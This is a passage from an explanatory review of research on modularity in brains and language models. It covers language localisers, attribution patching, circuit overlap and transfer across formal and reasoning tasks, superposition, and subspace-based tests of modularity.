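On this view, other kinds of thinking depend on other networks. The multiple demand network becomes more active as a task gets harder, whether the task is arithmetic, a logic puzzle or a memory test. The theory of mind network responds when someone thinks about what other people believe.

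These networks lie close together, which helps explain why researchers have disagreed about them. Fedorenko, Duncan and Kanwisher (2012), in *Language-Selective and Domain-General Regions Lie Side by Side within Broca's Area*, found that Broca's area contains regions quite specific to language next to regions that serve many tasks. Because the positions of these regions also vary from person to person, averaging over people can make separate systems look like one. In *Precision fMRI reveals densely interdigitated network patches with conserved motifs*, 4 of 10 people had patches that responded to language in a part of the frontal lobe that an average map assigns to a different network.

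Some researchers dispute Fedorenko's account of the language network. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Michael Hanna, Yonatan Belinkov and Sandro Pezzelle cite two critiques from 2024. Murphy and Woolnough think the case relies too heavily on brain scans, and Forkel and Hagoort question whether knowledge of language can be separated from its use at all. Others stress that language engages areas all over the brain. *The Extended Language Network* replies that a vivid description of a face may well activate visual areas, but those areas aren't specific to language because pictures activate them too.

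Mahowald and colleagues apply the distinction to language models. Formal linguistic competence is knowledge of a language's rules and regularities, such as which verb form follows "the keys". Functional linguistic competence is the ability to use language in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge and an understanding of other people. They suggest that a model that uses language as people do might need separate mechanisms for formal competence. If a model is organised like the brain, tasks that test formal competence should share parts that reasoning doesn't use. Those parts should handle word meanings as well as grammar, because the brain's language network responds to both.

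### A localiser for language models

Neuroscientists find the language network with a "localiser", a comparison of brain activity during two conditions. AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, used the same comparison on language models:

1. Give the model 240 sentences of 12 words each and 240 strings of 12 non-words.
2. Record the residual stream after every layer, treating each number in it as a unit. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 32 layers with 4,096 units each, or 131,072 in all.
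3. For each unit, calculate t = (average on sentences − average on non-words) / standard error of the difference.
4. Set the 1% of units with the highest t to zero, and compare the damage with that from zeroing as many random units.

Given "The quick brown fox", models with the chosen units zeroed produced strings of fragments, while models with random units zeroed usually still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog". Zeroing just 0.125% of the units noticeably lowered scores on grammar tests. The chosen units also responded more to ordinary sentences than to equations or computer code.

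None of this shows that reasoning is separate from language. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without these units can't understand its input, so it can't do any task posed in words. Someone with aphasia can play chess to show that they still reason well, but a damaged text model has no way to show this without words. Everything in the model might depend on these units.

Hanna and colleagues doubt that the selected units form a language network. A few units in a language model have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and just storing their values less precisely can ruin the model's performance. A search for large differences in activation is likely to pick up these outliers, and zeroing them would do great harm even if they had no special role in language. Zeroing a random 1% of units as a control doesn't rule this out, because a random 1% contains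 on average only 1% of the outliers.

The objection is weaker than it looks, because t doesn't depend on the size of a unit's activations. Multiplying them all by 20 would multiply the difference and its standard error equally. An outlier gets into the top 1% only if its response to sentences differs reliably from its response to non-words. Some outliers may well meet that condition, though, and losing a few could disable a model. Repeating the experiment with the outliers left intact would show how much of the damage came from removing them.

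The method has worked less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues compared models' responses to hard sums with their responses to easy ones, and did the same for stories about false beliefs and stories about outdated photographs. They found specialised units for reasoning in three of ten models and for social understanding in four.

Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, repeated this on 16 models with 3 to 90 billion parameters. Silencing the selected units did not reduce performance significantly more than silencing random ones. On a mathematics test, silencing the least active units lowered scores the most. Silencing units selected with arithmetic problems hurt performance on false-belief questions more than silencing units selected with false-belief stories. These results indicate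 that a unit can be especially active during a task without being especially important to it.

### How attribution patching scores a neuron

The other two studies choose parts by their estimated effect on the answer, using attribution patching, which multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between two inputs by the gradient. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on "The keys on the table" and 1 on "The key on the table". The model's preference for "are" is the logarithm of the probability of "are" divided by that of "is". If raising the neuron's activation by 1 would raise this preference by 0.5, the gradient is 0.5 and the score is

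(4 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.5

Replacing the neuron's activation with its value on the other sentence should therefore lower the preference by 1.5, making "are" about 4.5 times less probable relative to "is". This estimate assumes that the gradient stays constant as the activation falls from 4 to 1.

Hanna and colleagues reduce this error by averaging the gradient over several points between the two inputs. They also score the connections between components, called edges, instead of neurons. The score of an edge from A to B combines the change in A's output with the gradient at B's input.

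### Circuits that overlap and circuits that transfer

Hanna and colleagues compared five formal tasks with five functional ones in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The formal tasks were subject-verb agreement, choosing "he" or "she" to match a noun, choosing between "never" and "ever", naming a category such as "flower" for roses, and forming plurals of invented words. The functional tasks included tracking which object is in which box, choosing an end year later than a start year, and naming capitals.

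For each task, they added edges in order of importance until the circuit recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the original input but gave every edge outside the circuit its value from the alternative input. They then calculated

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score on the alternative input) / (whole model's score − score on the alternative input)

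If the whole model scores 4, the alternative input scores −4 and the circuit scores 2.8, its faithfulness is 6.8/8, or 85%. The same formula can measure how well one task's circuit performs another task. The medians were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap in edges | Faithfulness on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

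Hanna and colleagues found hardly any sign of a formal language system when they measured how much the circuits for different tasks overlap. They found some separation when they measured faithfulness, or how well one task's circuit performs other tasks. When they grouped tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five formal tasks fell into one group. The separation was clearer when they built circuits from whole components or from single numbers in a component's output. In the abstract of the journal version, they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every formal task needs all of them.

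That conclusion seems a little strong for the edge circuits. A typical formal circuit recovered only 11% of the model's performance on another formal task. This is more than it recovered on functional tasks, but far less than we would expect if formal tasks shared a module.

The two measures can disagree because overlap counts every edge equally. If two circuits of 100 edges each share ten edges, their overlap is only 10/190, or about 5%. But if those ten edges account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may perform the other's task quite well.

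Every circuit included all of the model's MLP blocks, and the edges common to all the circuits ran mostly between these blocks, at every depth. Leaving this "MLP backbone" out of the comparison lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10. In one model, circuits for sums written in symbols and for repeating random tokens overlapped with the formal circuits by an average of 9%, so writing reasoning tasks in English isn't the only cause of overlap.

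### Four domains in larger models

Han and colleagues, a different group, drew a much firmer conclusion from their six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. They also divided reasoning into three domains, where Hanna and colleagues had grouped everything except formal competence together. Their results varied a good deal between domains:

| Domain | Tasks | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Accuracy lost within domain | Accuracy lost in other domains |
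|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Language | 8 | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The last two columns show what happened when Han and colleagues disrupted the top neurons for one task and tested the model on others. The difference between the two columns was not statistically significant for social reasoning. Overall, the model lost an average of 25.9 points on tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Formal reasoning, with 20 tasks, accounts for about two-thirds of the same-domain pairs of tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average same-domain loss would be 19.1 points, still far more than the loss across domains.

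Han and colleagues assigned each task to one of four domains according to the brain network they expected it to engage. They note that nobody has tested many of these tasks in a brain scanner, so the match with the brain is partly a hypothesis. Still, an algorithm that grouped the tasks by shared model neurons, without being told the domains, largely recovered them. Its agreement with the domains was 0.78, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

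Tasks in a domain might share neurons only because they share words, such as words for materials in problems about objects or words for feelings in problems about people. To test this, Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on the smallest version of GPT-2, which does well on the language tasks but worse than chance on the reasoning tasks. If the words were enough to produce the four domains, all four should have appeared in GPT-2 too, but only language separated from the rest.

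GPT-2 is a good but imperfect control. Its top 0.1% of neurons is only about 37 per task, compared with at least 1,311 in the larger models, so its overlaps are noisier. It also differs from them in size and training. Comparing saved copies of one large model from before and after it learned to reason would better isolate the effect of ability.

Han and colleagues also grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, using four measures. The resulting groups agreed with the domains at only 0.39 at best. Belonging to the same domain still predicted shared neurons after they adjusted for similarity, but the effect was much smaller with a measure based on whole sentences (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Shared meaning may therefore explain part of the result, but probably not all of it.

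These comparisons covered only the prompts, but answers also differ between domains. The answer to a sum is a number, for example, while the answer to a question about emotions is a word like "sad". Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, provide some evidence that the form of the answer doesn't by itself determine which circuit a model uses. In the two models they describe most fully, circuits for sums written in digits overlapped relatively strongly with circuits for sums written in words. But the models used rather different circuits to calculate 2 * 1 + 3 and to spell it out as "two times one plus three".

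### Why the studies disagree

Model size is probably not the most important difference between the two studies, though it is the most obvious. Han and colleagues found 3.5 times as much overlap within domains as across them in their smallest model and 4.3 times as much in their largest, with no steady trend in between. Kisako and colleagues found that arithmetic and grammar used largely separate circuits in five models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Running Han and colleagues' analysis on the models that Hanna and colleagues used would be a direct test.

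The choice between neurons and edges cannot explain everything either, because Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with neurons and still found little overlap between most tasks. However, the two groups defined "neuron" differently. Hanna and colleagues counted each number that an attention head or MLP block adds to the residual stream, while Han and colleagues counted only the hidden units inside MLP blocks.

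Han and colleagues also scored neurons only at the last position before the answer. In the agreement circuit that Yao and colleagues found, ten neurons detect plural nouns at the subject, earlier in the sentence. A search at the last position would miss that activity. It is better at finding neurons that help choose the next word than neurons that help process the earlier text.

The cut-off seems to matter more. Han and colleagues repeated their analysis with larger and smaller sets of neurons. The figures for overlap below are averages over all six models, and those for accuracy come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B:

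| Neurons kept | Overlap within domains | Overlap across domains | Accuracy lost within domains | Accuracy lost across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

With the top 5% of neurons, overlap within domains is only 1.4 times the overlap across them, which is also the ratio between Hanna and colleagues' figures of 0.15 and 0.11. The match may be a coincidence, since 5% of neurons doesn't correspond to any particular share of edges. But it suggests that the two groups may have seen different parts of the same pattern, in which the most influential neurons are fairly specific to a domain and the many less influential ones are more widely shared.

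Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance. Two random sets of 0.1% would overlap by about 0.05%, and two random sets of 5% by 2.6%, so chance could account for roughly a third of the rise in overlap across domains from 3.0% to 10.2%. The small sets' 3.0% overlap across domains is low in absolute terms but 60 times what chance would produce.

The overlap measure also made the formal tasks look less alike in Hanna and colleagues' study, because it gives low scores to circuits of very different sizes. The circuits ranged from 0.71% of a model's edges for subject-verb agreement to 3.00% for the task about coloured objects. Even if the larger circuit contained all of the smaller one, their overlap would be only 0.71/3.00, or 24%. The formal tasks had both small and large circuits, so some pairs were bound to score low. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using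 sets of the same size for every task. But when Hanna and colleagues instead measured how much of one circuit another contained, the formal tasks still didn't form a clear group.

The choice of tasks is another likely reason. Five of Han and colleagues' eight language tasks test agreement, and three of those test agreement between a noun and a word such as "this" or "those". Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units, so Han and colleagues' result for language may partly show that agreement tasks share neurons. Hanna and colleagues' formal tasks were more varied. For a comparison with the brain, the most informative figure would be the overlap between agreement and word meaning, since the brain's language network handles both.

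### What minimal pairs leave out

Both groups used minimal pairs, which are two inputs that differ in one detail and have different correct answers. One of Han and colleagues' pairs is 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Suppose some neuron tells the rest of the model that the numbers have to be added, and its activation is 5 on both inputs. Its score is

(5 − 5) × gradient = 0

Attribution patching could rank a neuron as irrelevant to addition even if the model couldn't add without it. If the same neuron also helped with physical problems or grammar, it would be missing from both tasks' lists of important neurons, and the domains would look more separate than they are.

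Brain imaging works by subtraction too. Jamaa and colleagues explain that a localiser removes activity common to both conditions to leave only the activity of interest. For example, people use their visual system to read both sentences and non-words, so visual areas drop out of the comparison. Nobody concludes from this that reading doesn't require vision.

Minimal pairs such as "The keys" and "The key" remove much more, however. Comparing sentences with non-words leaves most of what the brain does to process a sentence, while comparing these two phrases leaves mainly the response to grammatical number. A brain scan based on such a narrow contrast would probably miss most of the language network.

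Two findings appear to conflict. When AlKhamissi and colleagues silenced the units that respond to sentences, their models could no longer make sense of text. Han and colleagues disrupted neurons for language tasks, and reasoning hardly got worse. Both results could hold if reasoning in words depends on general machinery for processing sentences. Comparing sentences with non-words can find that machinery, but comparing the two sentences of a minimal pair cancels it out, because both use it.

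Han and colleagues' main ablation has the same limitation. It replaces each chosen neuron's activation with its activation on the alternative input. If a language neuron has the same activation on 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, the replacement changes nothing, and the model would still get the sum right even if it depended heavily on that neuron.

Han and colleagues also set the neurons to zero in Qwen2.5-32B, which removes whatever they contribute to both inputs. Zeroing the neurons identified for language tasks lowered accuracy by 8.5 points on other language tasks and 0.7 points on tasks in other domains, so these neurons matter little to other domains. But the experiment didn't test neurons that the minimal pairs had already excluded.

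It also did much less damage within domains. The average loss fell from 32.9 points to 6.2 for formal reasoning and from 5.6 to 1.5 for social reasoning. Han and colleagues explain that their main method makes the neurons actively misleading, because it gives the model evidence for the wrong answer. The smaller figures are a better guide to how much one task depends on another task's top neurons, though other parts of the model may have made up for some of the loss.

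Minimal pairs also affect how to interpret Hanna and colleagues' circuits. In their test, everything outside the circuit takes its value from a very similar input, so components outside the circuit that work the same way for both inputs still help. A circuit with 85% faithfulness can distinguish the two inputs nearly as well as the whole model, but it might fail completely without the rest of the model.

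Researchers could look for the missing neurons by replacing each neuron's activation with its average over ordinary text when choosing the neurons, not only when testing them. The selection would then include neurons needed for both halves of a pair. If the domains still used different neurons, the case for separate systems would be much stronger.

### Which criteria the results meet

The results come closest to meeting the criterion of dissociability. In Han and colleagues' models, disrupting neurons for language tasks lowered scores by 20.4 points on language tasks and 0.5 points on other tasks, while disrupting neurons for the reasoning tasks lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. Because the effects cross over, the two abilities can't simply depend to different degrees on one shared resource. The evidence is strongest for language and formal reasoning, and weakest for social reasoning.

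There is also some support for domain specificity, in the sense that the most influential neurons for a task matter mainly for tasks of the same kind. But the figures fit a loose group of specialised parts better than a single language module. An overlap of 9.9% means that two language tasks share only about 18% of their top neurons, so each depends mostly on neurons that aren't among the most important for the other.

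Functional specialisation is harder to judge, because an attribution score measures how much a neuron matters but not what it does. The study didn't measure structural modularity either. The neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, and Han and colleagues didn't examine whether the neurons for one domain connect more strongly to each other than to other neurons.

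None of the three studies tested encapsulation, and Han and colleagues expect language and reasoning to interact. They point out that predicting the end of a detective novel may take logic, an understanding of people's motives and some physics, while the model also keeps track of the grammar. They think separate neurons would stop these computations from interfering with each other and would let a model improve at one without getting worse at another. Researchers could test the second idea by training a model further on arithmetic and checking whether its grammar gets worse.

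## How the choice of unit changes the verdict

Han and colleagues looked for modules among neurons, while Hanna and colleagues looked mostly among the connections between components. One can also look among directions in a layer's activations, which need not line up with single neurons. The same network can look modular under one of these descriptions but not another, as an example with two neurons shows.

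### Two signals in two neurons

Suppose a network has to report two signals, a and b. Its first neuron carries a + b and its second carries a − b, so it recovers the signals like this:

a = (first neuron + second neuron) / 2

b = (first neuron − second neuron) / 2

If a is 3 and b is 1, the neurons hold 4 and 2. Setting the first neuron to zero makes the network output 1 for a and −1 for b. Setting the second to zero makes it output 2 for both. Either ablation makes both answers wrong, so an experimenter who ablates neurons would conclude that the two tasks depend on the same parts.

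We can also plot the activity as the point (4, 2) on a graph with one axis for each neuron, and then rotate the axes by 45 degrees. Position along one new axis depends only on a, and position along the other only on b. Subtracting the neurons' average, 3, from each of them removes the direction for a. This leaves 1 and −1, so the network reports 0 for a but still gets b right. Setting both neurons to their average removes the direction for b, so the network reports 3 for a and 0 for b. The same network that showed no dissociation earlier now shows a perfect double dissociation.

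Both results are correct, and which one matters depends on what acts on the network. A stroke destroys cells, so in a brain the result for neurons would predict the symptoms. But a later neuron that weights these two equally receives 2a and nothing of b, so the rest of the network can use a direction as easily as a single neuron. Transformer components read the residual stream through weighted sums of this kind. Inside an MLP block, neurons are more plausibly the natural units, because the activation function acts on each one separately.

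### More features than dimensions

Rotation can't fully separate the signals when there are more signals than neurons. Suppose the first neuron also carries a third signal, c, so that the two neurons hold a + b + c and a − b. Removing the direction for a then removes half of c, and the other half lies along the direction for b. Two neurons allow only two directions at right angles, so no rotation can give each of the three signals a separate one.

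This arrangement, in which a layer codes more features than it has dimensions, is called superposition. It can still work if the signals rarely occur together, since they interfere with each other when they do. When only one is present, activity of 5 and 0 must mean c, and 5 and 5 must mean a.

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things could therefore result from rotation or from superposition. If the cause is rotation, choosing better directions will separate the tasks completely. If it is superposition, removing one feature will usually disturb others, whatever directions the experimenter chooses. In either case, two tasks that use different features may share a neuron, and are even more likely to share an attention head or a whole MLP block.

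### Parts that recur and parts that are specific

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, by Michael Li and Nishant Subramani, measured how much the size of the unit matters in language models. Li and Subramani used five models with up to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, working out who received an object, a multiple-choice question about colours, and easy and hard science questions. They examined each task's circuit for consistency, which is how far the same parts matter across examples of the task, and specificity, which is how much more ablating the circuit harms that task than others.

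They found the circuits in three steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, score every unit and keep the top 10%.
2. Put a unit in the task's circuit if it appears in at least half of these sets.
3. Ablate the circuit and measure the accuracy lost on this task and on the other five.

They measured consistency by reuse, the average share of an example's own set that belongs to the task's circuit. They measured specificity as the accuracy a task lost when they ablated its own circuit, minus the average loss when they ablated the other tasks' circuits. They did all this with each of two versions of attribution patching, EAP-IG and RelP, which calculate the gradient differently.

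| Units | Scoring method | Median reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific, while circuits of neurons were specific but rarely recurred. Li and Subramani found much the same pattern when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Neuron reuse is low but not negligible, since almost no neuron would appear in half of the examples if each example's top 10% were drawn at random.

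The result for large components is partly due to how few of them there are. Gemma 2 2B, one of the models, has 234 components, including 26 MLP blocks. The top 10% is 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so the circuits for different tasks were almost certain to be similar. A model without most of its MLP blocks can probably do very little, which would leave no difference between tasks to measure. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in Qwen3-4B about two-thirds of the components in each circuit were attention heads, and the specificity gap was still only 2.7 points.

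Li and Subramani also ablated the components that belonged to one task's circuit but not to another's. Addition was the only task whose components were clearly specific to it. Without them, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

Which components seem important for a task also depends partly on the scoring method. The circuits of components that EAP-IG and RelP identified for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, on a scale where 1 means identical, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. Changing the method therefore changed the circuit more than changing the task did. Attention heads made up 39 to 81% of RelP's circuits in Gemma 2 2B but very little of EAP-IG's.

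### Whether sparse features do better

If neurons rarely recur because of superposition, features should recur more often. Researchers often look for features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of directions, using only a few at a time. Li and Subramani repeated their experiment on Gemma 2 2B with 425,984 such features.

The features were about as specific as neurons. A task lost 28.3% more of its original accuracy when its own circuit was ablated than when another task's was, compared with 29.7% for neurons. Reuse averaged 17.3%, against 9.4% for neurons in the same model, but addition accounted for most of the difference. For heads and MLP blocks, reuse was at least 91% on every task. The feature circuits' one clear advantage was that they needed only about a tenth as many units as the neuron circuits.

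This is some evidence that superposition isn't the only reason for low consistency, but it comes from one model, and the features were imperfect. In one layer, they left 53% of the variation in the model's activity unexplained.

The task about who received an object suggests another reason why consistency can be low. A model could use one procedure for the whole task but apply it to different contents each time. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across examples left the model's accuracy at 100%, but ablating each example's own top features made the correct name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one example to the next. We should expect this if answering "Mary" and answering "John" need different features.

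Low specificity may not be a fault either. Li and Subramani suggest that models may develop operations that many tasks can use, much as the theory of neural reuse proposes for brains, and that these shared operations may help the models generalise. An induction head that every task needed would fail their specificity test, even though it had one clear job.

It is unclear how much of the observed reuse is useful in this way. Three attention heads in Llama-3.2-3B were common to all six tasks. Two attended to relevant words whatever the task, but the third attended mostly to the marker at the start of the text, which looks more like a background function than an ability.

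### Rewording a task

A model can use different circuits for the same task when the wording changes. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, treated connections between components as the units and found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject-verb agreement sentences in the smallest version of GPT-2. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped considerably within a group but hardly at all between groups. Circuits also differed between templates in other tasks and in another small model. Wu and colleagues argue that finding a complete circuit for a task may be infeasible, because a task can be worded in unlimited ways.

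Larger units are more stable here too. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reworded the instructions given to models that rate text. The components of the circuits for the original and reworded instructions always overlapped by more than 45%, even where the connections between components changed more.

A different circuit might mean a different way of doing the task, or just a different selection from parts that do the same thing. One test is whether the circuit for one version of the task also works on another. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, ran this test on 136 pairs of versions of the same task, in three models. The versions differed in more than wording, for example in how many people a sentence mentioned or how many numbers the model had to add.

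In 43 pairs, each circuit worked on the other version. In 86, only one did. For example, a circuit for adding three numbers could also add two, but a circuit for adding two couldn't add three. In seven pairs, neither circuit worked on the other version, which is the best evidence that a model was using different mechanisms for one task. Overlap predicted these outcomes poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 when both circuits worked on the other version, 0.55 when only one did and 0.45 when neither did.

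Rai and colleagues also showed that the usual procedure can hide such differences. In Llama-3.1-8B, a circuit for addition was useless for recalling which object is in which box, and the circuit for recalling boxes was nearly useless for addition. When they searched for a single circuit using a mixture of both tasks, they found one that recovered 92% of the model's performance on addition and 70% on the boxes. More than two-thirds of its connections came from only one of the two separate circuits. So a circuit that accounts for a whole set of examples may still combine two mechanisms.

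Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and count one mechanism as several. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept a copying task fixed and varied only how common the tokens were in the model's training text. They extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits for rare and common tokens had different connections, but they worked on each other's tokens. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the circuits were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this apparent division of labor "phantom specialization". To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to answer by one of two rules depending on a cue, and the tests distinguished the two rules.

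These findings are compatible. Using rarer words doesn't change what a copying task requires, while adding a third person to a sentence might.

The result of testing a circuit also depends on which connections researchers keep. Many keep every outgoing connection of the components they select, including connections outside the circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this could raise a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, compared with keeping only the selected connections.

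Two different circuits can do the same task on the same examples. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found a circuit in GPT-2 for identifying who received an object, then searched for another with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections in the two. Each circuit got every example right with all other connections set to zero.

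Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that a task has no unique circuit, and argue that superposition makes such alternatives likely. But the second circuit doesn't seem to work as a backup. When they removed the first circuit and left everything else in place, the model still had 93% of the second circuit's connections, yet it chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Either the 96 connections the two circuits share matter a great deal or the rest of the model interferes. A search that can choose freely among about 32,500 connections may find combinations that can do a task in isolation but don't do it in the intact model.

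### From neurons to subspaces

Circuits of heads or neurons still depend on units that the model's design provides. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, instead searched for the kind of direction that separated the tasks in the two-neuron example. They multiply a layer's activity by a matrix Q and divide the result into three parts:

Q × activity = (part for task A, part for task B, remainder)

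They distinguish three levels of modularity by what Q may do:

- Unit-level modularity: Q can only reorder the neurons, so each task must have neurons of its own.
- Orthogonal modularity: Q can also rotate the activity, so each task needs its own subspace, at right angles to the other's.
- Linear modularity: Q can also stretch and skew the activity, within limits, as long as the change is reversible. The subspaces no longer have to be at right angles.

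Each level includes the stricter ones. The two-neuron network fails at the first level and passes at the second.

Saha and colleagues applied this to a finding from 2019 by Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues, who are not the group that studied stroke patients. Yang's group trained recurrent networks to do many simple tasks of the kind used in neuroscience experiments, then compared how much each neuron's activity varied during two tasks:

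score = (variance in task A − variance in task B) / (variance in task A + variance in task B)

A neuron scores 1 if its activity varies only during task A, −1 if it varies only during task B, and 0 if it varies equally in both. Networks formed groups of specialised neurons when their activation function was softplus, whose output is never negative, but not when it was tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. According to Saha and colleagues, Yang's group concluded that the tanh networks lacked modular structure.

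Saha and colleagues trained new networks of 256 neurons on 11 of these tasks and concentrated on two that have little in common. One requires responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and the other choosing the stronger of two stimuli. The softplus and tanh networks were both more than 95% accurate. By the variance score, 74% of the neurons in the softplus networks were specialised for one of the two tasks, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

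They then trained Q so that each part contained enough information to answer its own task, removed one part at every time step and measured accuracy. Their dissociation index is

index = smaller intended loss − larger unintended loss

with negative values counted as zero. An intended loss is the fall in accuracy on the task whose part they removed, and an unintended loss is the fall on the other task.

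| Level | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
|---|---|---|
| Units, chosen by the variance score | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better set of neurons raised the score for tanh networks only to 0.08. The tanh networks therefore had subspaces that mostly belonged to one task, but no neurons that did. They were still less modular than the softplus networks at every level. These scores are the best the search found and may not be the best possible. For softplus networks, the search scored lower at the linear level than at the orthogonal one, which a perfect search could not do because every rotation is also a permitted linear map.

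In another experiment, even rotation failed. The networks received evidence about motion and colour together with a signal telling them which to report. They were 87.2% accurate on both, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the motion part found by a linear map lowered accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour part lowered it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. The index is therefore

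0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278

The index was close to zero at the unit and orthogonal levels. An index of 0.278 is better than it sounds, because a network reduced to guessing loses only about 37 points of accuracy. But removing everything outside the two parts also lowered accuracy to about 72% on both tasks, so the two parts didn't contain everything needed for the tasks.

### What the language results measured

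Saha and colleagues ablated subspaces only in the recurrent networks. For the vision and language models they used retrieval, which tests whether similar items lie close together in a subspace. Yet they write in the abstract that grammar and meaning in language models, and content and style in vision models, "dissociate under subspace ablation".

In the language experiment, they trained Q to bring paraphrases together in one subspace and sentences with the same grammatical template together in another. "Dogs bark at strangers" and "Cats hiss at visitors", for example, would be neighbours in the second subspace but not in the first. They then took new sentences and compared how often each subspace found the right kind of neighbour:

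grammar score = (success of grammar subspace − success of meaning subspace) / success of grammar subspace

Here "success" means finding a sentence with the same template. For Pythia-410M, the score was 0.33 when Q could only reorder units, 0.85 when it could rotate them and 0.94 when it could use any permitted linear map. For meaning, the scores were 0.16, 0.67 and 0.66 respectively. Information about grammar and meaning therefore lies in fairly separate directions, and looking at single units would miss most of this separation.

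As with Li and Kim's probes, this doesn't show that the model uses the information. In the networks that judged motion and colour, Saha and colleagues found a single direction that predicted the strength of the motion evidence well, but removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. The subspaces in Pythia could be similar. To find out, researchers would have to remove the grammar subspace and check whether the model starts to make agreement errors while still understanding what it reads. Saha and colleagues describe behavioural tests like this as a natural next step.

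### Whether the right map can find modules anywhere

There is an obvious worry about training a map to separate two tasks and then reporting that the tasks are separate. The worry is partly justified, as a little algebra shows. Suppose a network's activity is

activity = a × u + b × v

where u and v are the directions that carry the signals a and b. Unless u and v lie on the same line, some reversible linear map turns u into the first axis and v into the second. Removing the first coordinate then removes a and leaves b untouched. For two single signals, then, linear modularity is almost guaranteed. Orthogonal modularity is a stricter test, because u and v have to be at right angles already.

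Limiting how much the map can distort the activity makes the linear test stricter. The usual measure of distortion is the condition number, the ratio between the map's greatest and least stretching. To separate two directions at an angle θ, the map needs a condition number of at least

1 / tan(θ/2)

The condition number is 1 for two directions at right angles and about 11 for two directions 10 degrees apart. In a vision model, a few of the maps that Saha and colleagues trained had condition numbers of around 10,000. With two signals, that would be enough to separate directions a hundredth of a degree apart. The researchers report that most maps were far less extreme and that the separation didn't depend on the extreme ones.

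If the map is unrestricted, the worry is fully justified. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studies maps that match parts of a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. It proves that, under fairly mild assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. The usual test of a map is to take the activity that supposedly holds one step's result, swap it between two inputs, and check whether the network's answer changes as the algorithm predicts. In practice, flexible maps passed this test perfectly on the task about who received an object, even in language models that had random weights and had learned nothing.

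If the activity still contains all the information in the input, a flexible map can recover the input and carry out the algorithm's steps itself. Sutter and colleagues note that using only linear maps avoids this problem, but then a search may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly.

Saha and colleagues used only linear maps and ran several controls. In the motion and colour networks, trained maps had an average index of 0.261. Random maps with the same amount of distortion averaged 0.0009, and maps trained on shuffled answers averaged 0.010. These controls show that flexibility alone isn't enough to produce the higher index. However, training on shuffled answers doesn't favour directions that matter to either task, so the low index of those maps is not very surprising.

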